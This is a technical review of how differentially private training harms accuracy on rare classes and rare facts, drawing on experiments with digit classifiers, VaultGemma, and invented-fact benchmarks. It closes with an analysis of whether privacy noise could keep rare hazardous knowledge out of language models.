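Similar experiments by other researchers found larger losses. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) reports that accuracy dropped by 68 percentage points for "8" and 7 points for the other digits. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022), accuracy on "8" fell from 84.3% to 26.3% at an ε of 5.90. The effect's direction is well established for this digit, but its size depends heavily on the network and training settings.

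### Four explanations and how to test them

The digit experiment fits several explanations, which make different predictions about other data.

| Explanation | Groups that should lose most | Change that should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping shortens long gradients | Groups with long gradients, even if they are large | A higher clipping bound |
| Noise outweighs the sum of a few gradients | Groups with few examples | Larger batches or less noise |
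| Clipping turns the average gradient in a wrong direction | Groups whose gradients clipping shortens more than others | Shortening all gradients by the same factor |
| Noise pushes borderline cases over a decision boundary | Groups about which the model is least certain | Less noise, or more clearly separated classes |

Xu and colleagues trained models to predict income from the Adult census dataset and found that men lost more accuracy than women, even though men are the majority in the data. A shortage of examples can't explain that result. Xu and colleagues point to the length of the gradients, which depends on the complexity of a group's data as well as the amount.

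Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, give a mathematical reason why noise can also harm a large group. They calculate how much one step of DP-SGD adds to a group's expected loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The part due to noise is approximately

extra loss from noise = ½ × (learning rate)² × noise variance × curvature

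The curvature measures how sharply the group's loss rises when the parameters move in random directions. The formula does not include the number of examples in the group.

In a simple classifier, curvature is high for cases near a decision boundary, where the model is unsure of the answer. Curvature is proportional to one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. With two answers, this factor is 0.5 if the model is evenly split and about 0.02 if it is 99% certain. All else equal, the same noise therefore harms the uncertain case about 25 times as much.

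Group size still matters over a whole run. The formula describes the damage from one step, and later steps can repair some of it. A small group contributes little to the average gradient, so the damage to it should last longer. This is an inference from the formula, but it would explain why a group that is both rare and hard does especially badly.

Tran and colleagues also prove that clipping harms one group more than another if its average gradient is sufficiently long. The condition is hard to meet for a small group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its gradient must be about 250 times as long as the majority's. In the digit experiment it was roughly ten times as long, so the theorem can't explain that result. The proof also assumes a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks generally don't have. Still, in Tran and colleagues' experiments on a bank's customer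 data, the group with longer gradients lost more.

### When clipping changes the direction of learning

Esipova and colleagues argue that the more serious problem is that clipping changes the direction of the average gradient. In the three-gradient example from the first section, clipping changed the sum from (4.4, 4) to (2.0, 0.8). This turned the update toward the common lesson, from about 42 degrees away from that lesson's direction to about 22 degrees away.

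A higher learning rate can compensate for steps that are too short, but it can't correct their direction. To compare the two errors, Esipova and colleagues trained two digit models without noise, one with steps of the clipped length in the original direction and the other with steps of the original length in the clipped direction. Accuracy on "8" was 93.5% with the clipped length and 84.1% with the clipped direction. Accuracy on "2" was 99.0% and 96.8%, respectively.

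This is good evidence that direction matters more than length, at least for this digit. Neither model was trained with noise, so the result doesn't show how direction compares with noise. Esipova and colleagues argue that errors in direction build up over training while noise tends to cancel out. But noise cancels only in part, and what remains may still be stronger than an isolated lesson. In their full private training, scaling all gradients equally nearly removed the direction error and narrowed the gap between "2" and "8", but did not close it.

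*Privacy at a Price* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) suggests that noise can matter more than clipping. They trained models on census, bank and digit data with clipping bounds of 1, 2 and 10 and a wide range of noise multipliers. On the census data, the accuracy gap began to grow when ε fell to about 1 with a clipping bound of 10, but only when ε fell to about 0.1 with a bound of 1. If clipping were the main cause, the lower bound should have made the gap worse.

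The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of clipping. The noise is proportional to the clipping bound, so lowering the bound also reduces the noise in each update at the same ε. It also shortens the steps, much as a lower learning rate would. Tran and colleagues' analysis suggests that clipping dominates when the bound is low and noise dominates when it is high, so both explanations can be right in different runs.

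### A theory of the long tail

The theory by Zhang and colleagues, which compares features shared by a class with patterns particular to one image, brings clipping, noise and group size into the same equations. Its clipping factor for a class is

clipping factor = clipping bound / (strength of shared feature + size of individual variation)

If the clipping bound and the feature strength are both 1 and the variation has size 3, the factor is 0.25. If the variation grows to 7, the factor falls to 0.125, so clipping slows learning more in classes whose images vary more. In the theory, memorization builds up over the training steps at a rate proportional to this factor, while noise counteracts the buildup.

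Zhang and colleagues then derive an upper limit on the training loss. One part of it shrinks toward zero as training goes on, but the other part remains. After substituting the clipping factor and leaving out terms that are the same for every class, the part that remains is proportional to

(noise / clipping bound) × (feature + variation)² / (number of images × feature²)

Rarity and difficulty are separate quantities in this expression, which is an upper limit on the loss. Halving the number of images in a class doubles the limit. With a feature of strength 1, increasing the variation from 1 to 3 quadruples the limit, and the class would need four times as many images to bring it back down. The actual loss may not change in these proportions, because the expression only limits how large it can be.

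The main theorem is about errors on new images. For a network that relies on the shared feature, noise matters mostly along that feature's direction. For a network that relies on memorized patterns, the harm from noise grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. The artificial images had 1,000 dimensions, so this factor is about 32. In ordinary training, more distinctive images can be easier to classify because the network can use their individual patterns. The theory no longer predicts that benefit once noise is strong enough.

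Every class in the artificial data had 100 training images, so differences in class size could not affect the results. At an ε of 8, private training still did badly when the shared feature was weak, even if the individual patterns were highly distinctive. Ordinary training could use those patterns to reach a low error.

Besides using a small network, the theory assumes that each batch contains at least a fixed fraction of the dataset and that the loss on any example never falls below a fixed positive value. It also defines long-tailed images by how closely their individual patterns match what an ordinary network has learned. Like the experiments on real images, it therefore doesn't directly measure the effect of a low support count.

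### Rare labels and the choice of optimizer

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model, also affects how well the model learns rare lessons. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) studies data with a few common labels and many rare ones. Next-word prediction has this form, with each possible next word as a label.

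A rare label contributes a small share of the average gradient, so its parameters change slowly. A higher learning rate would speed them up but make the parameters for common labels unstable. Clipping each example's gradient doesn't solve this. If one label has a hundred times as many examples as another, and the gradients within each label point in similar directions, the common label still contributes about a hundred times as much to the average gradient.

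Adam, a widely used optimizer, deals with the problem in ordinary training by dividing each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the gradient is 0.1 for a common label and 0.001 for a rare one, both produce a step of about 1 after the division. Adding privacy noise with a standard deviation of 1 would dominate both estimates. Adam would then divide both gradients by about 1, and the rare label's average step would again be a hundred times smaller than the common label's.

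The size of the noise is public, so an optimizer can subtract the noise's expected contribution from the estimate. Tang and colleagues tested DP-AdamBC, an optimizer that does this. They generated 8,192 examples with random inputs and assigned them to 255 classes of very different sizes. The inputs were unrelated to the classes, so the model could do well only by memorizing examples. The table gives accuracy on the training data.

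| Examples per class | Plain private gradient descent | With momentum | DP-Adam | DP-AdamBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 100% | 92.3% | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| 128 | 0% | 41% | 36% | 47% |
| 8 | under 1% | 2–3% | 1–2% | 9.5% |

Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, also helped. The clipping bound and noise multiplier were the same throughout, so the large differences at 128 examples come from the optimizer. At eight examples, even the best result was below 10%. A better optimizer could therefore help a model learn some moderately rare lessons, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the same for very rare ones.

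The effect was milder when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models on new text. For a word that appeared about 30,000 times, accuracy was 66% with plain private gradient descent and 75% with DP-AdamBC. For the rarest words, all the optimizers did about equally badly. Tang and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the examples less alike in how the model represented them, which would weaken the link between a word's frequency and its total push.

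### When privacy does not widen the gap

The accuracy gap between groups can shrink because the model gets worse for everyone. Yang and colleagues found that as they added noise, the gap first widened and then narrowed until it almost disappeared. By then, the models' accuracy was close to random guessing for every group. A small gap between common and rare cases is therefore reassuring only if accuracy on both is still high.

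Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They took an image model already trained on 14 million public pictures and fine-tuned it privately on chest X-rays. On one dataset, the private model had an AUC of 89.24% at an ε of 8, compared with 89.97% for the same model without privacy. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with a condition above a random image without it.

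On a second X-ray dataset, Berrada and colleagues compared patient groups by age, sex and race. The differences between groups were about the same with and without private training. Results for small groups varied more, but the average change from private training was close to zero regardless of group size.

One likely reason is that the groups shared most of what the model had to learn. A condition that looks similar on the X-rays of older and younger patients can be learned from both, so the support count for recognizing it is much larger than the size of the smaller group. Public pretraining may also have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face and species models had it too. Berrada and colleagues also used much larger batches than is usual and tuned the noise multiplier carefully. Their comparison by patient group doesn't show what happens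 to rare medical conditions.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether disparate impact arises mainly because developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. They trained models on six datasets at an ε of 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each. With reused settings, privacy lowered overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap on four. One of the two exceptions was an employment dataset with very unequal group sizes.

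Choosing new settings for private training improved overall accuracy on every dataset. It reduced the accuracy gap on three datasets, but brought the gap back to the level of ordinary training on only one, which was about repeat arrests. It did not significantly reduce the gap for the rare "8" in MNIST. Private training worsened both accuracy and the gap at every setting except those that already worked badly without privacy.

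Whether privacy widens the gap between groups also depends on the measure. On the Adult census data, it widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, while on the employment data it did the reverse. Berrada and colleagues' result for X-rays is in AUC, so it doesn't guarantee that the gap in correct yes-or-no decisions also stayed the same.

### Adding the noise to votes instead of gradients

If the combination of clipping and noise in every update causes most of the harm to rare classes, a private method that avoids this combination should harm them less. One such method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), splits the private data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on the labels of public examples. PATE adds noise to the vote counts and trains a final model, the student, on the winning labels.

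In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on MNIST with 500 images of "8" and 5,000 of each other digit. At the same ε, PATE was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on "8". They suggest this is because PATE's teachers learn without noise and make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the teachers vote.

The advantage disappeared on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in which "8" had half as many images as the other digits. Both methods recognized "8" less than 5% of the time. The number of teachers also mattered. Ten worked best in the tests. With 250 teachers on MNIST, each teacher had only about two images of "8", and accuracy on that digit was close to zero.

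For a lesson with a support count of three, PATE could do worse than these results suggest. With 50 teachers, at most three would have been trained on the lesson. If the other 47 agreed on a different answer, that answer would win the vote even without noise. The student also learns only from the public examples that the teachers label, so it might never encounter the lesson. These are inferences from the method, and they apply equally to a hazardous detail and a safety lesson.

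PATE can also make a rare class rarer in generated images. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), a separate paper with a similar title, compares private versions of image generators trained on digits. The PATE version showed much smaller disparities overall, but as privacy increased, the rare class made up an even smaller share of its output. The DP-SGD version moved toward equal shares of each class.

### Rarity and difficulty are separate causes

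Difficulty can cause losses even when classes are the same size, as in Zhang and colleagues' artificial data with 100 images per class. It can also outweigh the advantage of a larger group, as it may have for men in the census data. A fairly rare class can survive if it is easy enough to learn, as reptiles did.

Rarity also causes losses when rare examples are no harder to learn than common ones. Tang and colleagues used random inputs, so no class was harder than another, but accuracy still fell steeply as classes got smaller. The emoji shortcut in the tweets was about equally simple for both dialects, but the private models learned it less well for the rare dialect. The losses can be much larger when examples are both rare and hard to learn, as with the digit "8".

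Two safety lessons with the same support count could therefore have different chances of being retained. General emergency advice should be easier to retain than the exception for honey, because a model may give that exception and the usual caution nearly equal probability, and the same amount of noise does the most harm when two options are that close.

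## Measuring which facts language models lose

A language model has to produce a fact itself, while a classifier only has to choose among a few labels. Private training harms this kind of recall much more than the best-case estimate for an isolated lesson suggests. In one experiment, a model trained with DP-SGD correctly answered fewer than one in twenty questions about invented facts that each appeared in about 200 articles. The same model trained without privacy correctly answered more than nine in ten.

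### VaultGemma recites nothing but knows less

VaultGemma's developers tested whether the model recites its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from that data and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens of each passage. The paper *VaultGemma* reports no matches, even counting continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy recited some passages in the same test.

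A sample of a million can't rule out recitation. If the passages were chosen at random, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at 95% confidence, or about 38,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences. The test also can't detect facts that the model has learned but states in other words.

VaultGemma answers far fewer factual questions correctly than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size. The difference is clearest on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no answer options.

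| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% | about 0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag (likely next events) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% | 25% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16% | 49.28% | not given | 33% |

VaultGemma keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's score on SIQA, 58% on ARC-Easy, 39% on HellaSwag and 28% on TriviaQA, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. The loss is largest for facts, but it extends to common sense, which HellaSwag mainly tests. Noise may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 was trained on a different mixture of data.

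VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each copy of a text separately, so it is weaker for text that recurs. If a document appears in the data seven times, the maximum, the group privacy rule gives a combined ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.09%. An ε of 14 allows a 1.2-million-fold increase in probability.

This is still a strong limit on word-for-word recitation. A model that had never seen a particular 50-token passage would have almost no chance of producing it, so the limit stays near 0.09%. But with seven copies, the rule can't limit the chance of producing a short fact that starts at one in a million, and with eleven or more it doesn't limit recitation either. The test is therefore the only evidence against recitation of widely copied text.

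### Facts in 200 articles

TriviaQA doesn't show how many training documents support each answer. In *CONTINUOUSBENCH*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) controlled that number by inventing the facts. They created 600 fictional creatures called Geminon, modeled on Pokémon, and gave each one a type, an ability, fighting statistics, a height and a weight. A language model then wrote encyclopedia entries, trainers' journals, evolution histories and comparisons about them.

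The training set contains about 200,000 of these articles. For 480 of the creatures, each fact appears in about 200 articles on average. Each of the other 120 creatures has only one article. The questions are short, such as what a creature's defense score is. A model that hasn't read the articles gets about 1% right.

The benchmark is mainly for evaluating synthetic text. A hospital, for example, might privately train a model on patient notes and then share the model's output instead of the notes. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on the articles, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on those. They also tried private training directly on the original articles, which is closer to what a developer using DP-SGD would do.

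These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters.

| Training | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.1% |
| Original articles, no privacy | 96.4% |
| Synthetic articles, no privacy | 92.5% |
| Synthetic articles, ε = 100 | 13.7% or 3.78% |
| Synthetic articles, ε = 10 | 3.86% or 2.92% |
| Original articles, DP-SGD at ε = 100 | 4.26% |
| Original articles, DP-SGD at ε = 10 | 2.53% |

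Two rows have two figures because the paper's main text gives higher numbers than its detailed results. The lower figures are probably right, at least for ε = 100, because the detailed results list the main text's 13.7% as the score for a smaller generator under a looser scoring rule. Private training loses most of the facts with either set of figures.

Direct training did about as badly as the private generator. If the generator had learned the facts but failed to write them down, direct training would have avoided the problem, so the model mostly failed to learn the facts.

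At ε = 100, the guarantee is too weak to limit what the model can learn from even one article, yet the model still lost facts stated in 200 articles. A developer therefore can't assume that a weak guarantee will preserve knowledge. The signal-to-noise formula doesn't predict this failure. At ε = 10, it gives 200 perfectly aligned articles a ratio of at least 28, so real articles are evidently far from perfectly aligned.

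Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping is partly responsible. Names and numbers are harder for the model to predict than ordinary words, so they tend to produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks most. The model would then learn the style of the articles better than their content. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

Creatures' classifications survived better than other facts. The models trained on private synthetic text could still give some of them, such as "Frost Geminon". Liu and colleagues think this is because such answers have a simple structure and are easier to infer from surface patterns. A model can't guess a defense score of 63 that way. Similarly, the honey dose for a swallowed battery is harder to guess than the advice to go to a hospital.

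After training on private synthetic text, the 4B model correctly answered 0.8% of questions about creatures with a single article (singletons), about the same as with no training. But it answered only 5.0% correctly after ordinary training on the original articles. That training went through the data about 1.6 times, too few to teach most singletons even without noise. The result is consistent with noise erasing singletons, but it can't show how many the noise erased.

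### News stories with hundreds of reports

Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on real news from September 2025, which the models had not seen. One question was who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan. They counted the articles that support an answer by retrieving about a thousand candidates per question, giving each one to a language model, and checking whether the model could then answer correctly. They checked only these candidates, so the true counts may be higher.

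Liu and colleagues found that models trained on private synthetic text began to outperform an untrained model at around 600 supporting articles. Their detailed results for direct training cover overlapping groups, such as all questions with at least 400 articles. Separating the groups gives the following figures for the 4B model.

| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD, ε = 100 | No privacy |
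| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 200 | 855 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 32% |
| 200–399 | 294 | 14% | 18% | 20% | 54% |
| 400–599 | 133 | 13% | 20% | 26% | 71% |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16% | 28% | 39% | 85% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 17% | 31% | 57% | 93% |

For questions with fewer than 200 articles, private training raised the number of correct answers only from 39 to 51, while training without privacy raised it to 275. Above that, the gain from private training grew gradually, with no sharp threshold at 600. Even with 800 or more articles, the model at ε = 10 answered only about a third as many questions correctly as the model trained without privacy.

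These groups differ in more than the number of articles. Widely covered events may involve people the model has already learned about, and the answers to questions about these events may be easier to guess. A model that has already learned a veteran referee's name only has to connect it to a new match, but it has to learn everything about an invented creature. Facts about familiar subjects may therefore need fewer examples, which could explain why a few hundred news articles helped more than 200 articles about a creature.

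### Repeating one sentence

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They invented 30 one-sentence facts, such as the capital or currency of a made-up country, and repeated each one between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, for 15 passes. They grouped the facts by number of repetitions, five to a group, and counted a group as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%.

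| ε | Noise multiplier | Repetitions per pass that pretrained GPT-2 needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | 0 | 1 |
| 1,311 | 0.1 | 7 or 30 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 13 | 0.7 | more than 60 |
| 6 | 1.0 | more than 60 |

Ramesh and colleagues report both 7 and 30 as the number of repetitions the pretrained model needed at an ε of 1,311. Seven fits better with the rest of the results, because a GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 at this setting and they describe a large gap between the two models. The randomly initialized model learned nothing at the stricter settings.

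At an ε of 13 or less, even showing the model the same sentence 900 times over the whole run was not enough for the model to learn it. The experiment was too small for such numbers to serve as targets for a large training set. Each pass contained only 580 sentences, counting repetitions, so a fact with 60 copies made up more than a tenth of the data. A tenth of VaultGemma's data would be over a billion sequences.

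The link between ε and the threshold also depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of 64, each sentence entered about one batch in nine. If the dataset were a hundred times larger and everything else stayed the same, each sentence would enter a batch a hundredth as often. That would make ε much smaller and give each copy of a fact much less influence on the model, so a statement such as "ε = 30 requires 60 repetitions" would no longer be true.

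Other differences could raise or lower the threshold. The run had only about 136 updates, compared with VaultGemma's 100,000, and the 30 facts had no related text to reinforce them. On the other hand, each sentence appeared in a far larger share of the batches than a VaultGemma sequence does. The general pattern probably carries over: more noise requires more repetition, and a model with relevant earlier training needs less repetition.

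### False claims where facts are missing

A model that has failed to learn a fact could output "I don't know" or leave the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues tested what happens in longer texts by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to write a Wikipedia article from its title. The training data included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science. None of these articles were in GPT-J's earlier training data, although it had probably learned many of the scientific concepts from other sources. Another 20,000 articles made the dataset large enough for private training.

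The results were scored with FactScore, which uses a language model to split a text into single claims and check each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims the article supports.

| Topics | Before fine-tuning | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, new articles | 32.9 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Science, new articles | 52.1 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 56.1 |
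| Older articles, not used in fine-tuning | 29.7 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI topics by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16 and slightly lowered it at ε = 8, though that drop could be due to chance. On science topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by four points, and the private models gained a little over a third as much.

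The private models made almost as many claims as the ordinary one. On AI topics, the average text contained 10.2 claims at ε = 8 and 11.1 without privacy. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 3.2 supported and 7.0 unsupported claims with privacy, compared with 4.2 and 6.9 without. In this case, privacy mainly reduced the number of supported claims, while the number of unsupported ones stayed about the same.

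The texts contain no sign of what is missing. For example, AlphaEvolve is an AI system that Google DeepMind built to design algorithms, but both private models described it as a shooter video game and invented details about its enemies or developers. The model trained without privacy was also wrong about AlphaEvolve's use, but it came closer by describing a tool for generating molecular structures.

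The models repeated many false claims when they wrote about the same topic again. On science topics, 28% of the groups of similar unsupported claims appeared in more than one text at ε = 8, compared with 23% without privacy. On AI topics, about 25% did in both cases. Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of its errors.

Human readers found a similar difference. Five computer science students checked claims from 30 pairs of AI-written articles. Where both models had scored at least 50%, the students judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims, compared with 32% of the claims from the model trained at ε = 16. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims, so small differences in FactScore are unreliable.

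VaultGemma, which had privacy from the start, also wrote less accurately than the ordinary Gemma models.

| Topics | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, a 2019 model that could not have seen these articles. Gemma 2 is a useful comparison because it shares VaultGemma's mixture of training data, but it is twice as large. No published model differs from VaultGemma only in privacy, so these scores can't isolate the effect of noise.

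When the fact concerns safety, a parent who asks for the honey dose may get a wrong number, stated confidently. This is an inference, since nobody tested such questions. Ramesh and colleagues also did not study later training that teaches models to admit uncertainty, which might prevent some of these answers.

### Why noise can favor false answers

To look for a cause, Ramesh and colleagues examined the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They measured the effective vocabulary, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. A model split evenly among four tokens has an effective vocabulary of four. Privately fine-tuned models had larger effective vocabularies, and the increase was greater at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

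A simpler experiment shows how noise can do this. Ramesh and colleagues built a model that predicts each word from counts of how often it followed the previous word. Each sentence named a person, a food and a place, and 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations were true. They added random noise to every count and replaced negative results with zero. A pair that never occurred has a count of zero, so noise can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The more noise they added, the more false combinations the model produced.

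DP-SGD adds noise to gradients instead of counts, so the comparison is only suggestive. A flatter distribution also can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models' predictions became less certain on older Wikipedia articles too, yet their factual scores there barely changed. The private and ordinary models' sets of likely tokens overlapped by about 0.71 on the older articles and 0.62 on the new ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise probably does more harm when it changes which tokens are likely than when it only flattens their probabilities.

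### Fine-tuning leaves earlier knowledge largely intact

Private fine-tuning made new facts hard to learn but did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in ordinary pretraining. After fine-tuning with or without DP, scores on older articles ranged from 29.5 to 30.6, close to the 29.7 before fine-tuning. This matters for anyone who plans to use DP only in fine-tuning.

A rare safety fact or hazardous fact that the model already knows may therefore survive private fine-tuning. The evidence is limited to an average over 250 randomly chosen articles, and about 70% of the models' claims were already wrong or unsupported. A few rare facts could have disappeared without changing that average.

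### Scores that hide the loss

Developers often judge language models by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text. Ramesh and colleagues found that their private models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model did, even though the private models' claims were less accurate. Training loss also fell steadily at ε = 8, but accuracy on AI topics did not improve.

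Perplexity on real, unseen articles is more useful but can still mislead. In Liu and colleagues' news experiment, the 4B model's perplexity was about 5.1 without privacy, 6.9 at ε = 100 and 7.1 at ε = 10. Private training clearly worsened perplexity, but the two private models look almost the same. Yet for facts with at least 800 supporting articles, training with the same settings gave 57% correct answers at ε = 100 and 31% at ε = 10.

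Measures of style can be even more misleading. MAUVE compares the overall distribution of generated texts with that of real ones, and a higher score means greater similarity. For the articles about invented creatures, two separate samples of the original text scored 0.87 against each other. Synthetic text from the 4B generator scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10, while accuracy fell from 92.5% to below 4%. The private articles still had the right format and topics but had lost the facts. On news, MAUVE fell further, from 0.74 to 0.43, so it can be of some use as a warning.

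Private Evolution is an extreme case because it doesn't train the generator at all. An existing model writes candidate texts, and the method privately selects those that most resemble the real ones. Liu and colleagues found that the selected texts were reasonably similar to the originals by a standard measure. But a one-billion-parameter model trained on them answered only 0.2% of the questions about creatures correctly, compared with 1.0% before training. The existing model had never encountered these creatures, so selecting among its texts could not supply facts about them.

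A single lost fact barely changes perplexity. Suppose a 200-token article contains the honey dose in two tokens, and private training lowers the probability of each from 90% to 1%. The model would almost never give the right dose, but the article's perplexity would rise by less than 5%. Perplexity over a test set with a thousand other articles would rise by about 0.005%.

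## Deciding whether noise can keep hazardous knowledge out

If a model trained with privacy noise fails to learn facts that appear in 200 articles, it should also fail to learn a dangerous detail that appears in only three documents. A developer might therefore want the noise to keep such details out of a model, even with no interest in privacy.

Noise has two advantages for keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model. It acts on every rare detail, including hazards that nobody has recognized, whereas a filter removes only what someone thought to look for. The privacy guarantee also provably limits the model's chance of learning a detail stated only a few times. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, three training sequences that state a detail can raise that chance from one in a million to at most about 400 in a million.

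This limit still holds if someone later fine-tunes the model on other texts to bring out hidden knowledge. DP covers any property of the trained model, including whether it would state the detail after further training on, say, ordinary biology textbooks. Many methods for removing knowledge from a finished model fail this kind of test.

Noise works as a hazard filter only if the hazardous detail is rare in the training data, the model can't work it out from more common knowledge, and users can't easily supply it later. The developer must also accept losing harmless knowledge that is equally rare.

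### How often a hazardous detail recurs

Dangerous technical information makes up a small share of the web, but in a huge dataset that can still be many documents. A detail from a research paper may also appear in a preprint, a review article, a textbook, a thesis and several sites that repost them. Each of these counts as at least one record, and VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't limit how much the model can learn from a detail that appears in more than ten records.

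*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much training text covers hazardous biology. The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biological topics that people could misuse. In a large pretraining dataset, 8.42% of documents contained two or more of these terms. Many of those documents must have been harmless, because the list included words as general as "pathogen". The list flagged 9.36% of documents in the data for a later stage of training, and a classifier then cleared almost half of them. The researchers did not count how often any single fact appeared, but a subject with tens of thousands of documents probably doesn't consist mainly of facts stated once.

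Text about a hazard can also appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted French. A search for documents about a hazard would miss such passages, so it would tend to underestimate the support count.

Searching for the detail itself gives a better count. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, did this for harmless facts, such as capitals and authors, in the training data of the open language model OLMo-7B. They counted how often a question's subject and its answer occurred within 200 tokens of each other. This method misses paraphrases and includes passages that mention both without connecting them, but a developer could start with it.

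If a hazardous detail appears in no more than about three training sequences, the guarantee at VaultGemma's settings usefully limits what the model can learn about it. Noise would probably erase many details that appear in roughly ten to several hundred sequences, but only tests could show which ones. If thousands of documents support a detail, a developer should expect the model to learn it.

A hazard filter can also fail even when the model's average accuracy on hazardous questions is low. If a model gives the right detail in 5% of its answers, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone with enough training to check the answers could then pick out the right one, though others might not recognize it.

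### Working the detail out from other knowledge

If a model would work out a hazardous detail in 30% of training runs without ever seeing it, hiding the few records that state it leaves the risk at about 30%.

Dangerous and ordinary science overlap a good deal. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compared how a 14-billion-parameter model represents questions about hazardous biology and ordinary virology. When they reduced the representations to two dimensions, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. This suggests that training on ordinary virology texts changes the model partly in the same direction as training on hazardous texts, which would raise the signal-to-noise ratio for the hazardous knowledge. It doesn't prove that the model can derive one kind of knowledge from the other.

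Noise is therefore most promising for keeping out arbitrary details, such as an exact figure that can't be derived from general principles. It is much less promising for a method that a knowledgeable reader could reconstruct from several textbooks. A model that keeps the textbook knowledge may also help someone look for the missing figure elsewhere. Models should be able to reconstruct more as they get better at reasoning, and the privacy guarantee doesn't limit this.

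### Supplying the detail later

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models that lack hazardous knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt. They trained models on data with the risky biology filtered out, then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. A privately trained model should do the same, since the noise affects what it learned in training and not its ability to read a prompt.

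This matters less if the user has to find the document first. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone with a search tool could read the document without the model's help. The risk is greater when a model can search thousands of papers by itself and combine what it finds.

Fine-tuning could also give the model the missing details, because the privacy guarantee covers only the original training run. Someone with a copy of the model could train it without noise on documents that state those details. If the details are very obscure, the main obstacle is getting the documents, and a person who has them may not need the model. But a collection of papers is easier to find than a person who understands all of them, so a model trained on the papers could still help.

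We can only infer how fast a privately trained model would relearn a hazardous subject. Noise tends to preserve what many training examples have in common, so the model would probably retain the ordinary biology around the missing details. A filter that removes most texts on a subject also removes some of this background, so relearning should be slower than after training with noise.

### The harmless knowledge that goes with it

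Noise erases facts because they are rare, regardless of their content, so it would also erase harmless facts that are as rare as the hazardous ones. If one rare fact in a thousand were hazardous, noise that erased it would also erase most of the other 999, perhaps including the treatment for a rare poisoning.

The experiment with invented creatures suggests an even worse tradeoff. The model learned so few singletons from ordinary training that private training could remove little, yet private training still lost most of the facts that about 200 articles supported.

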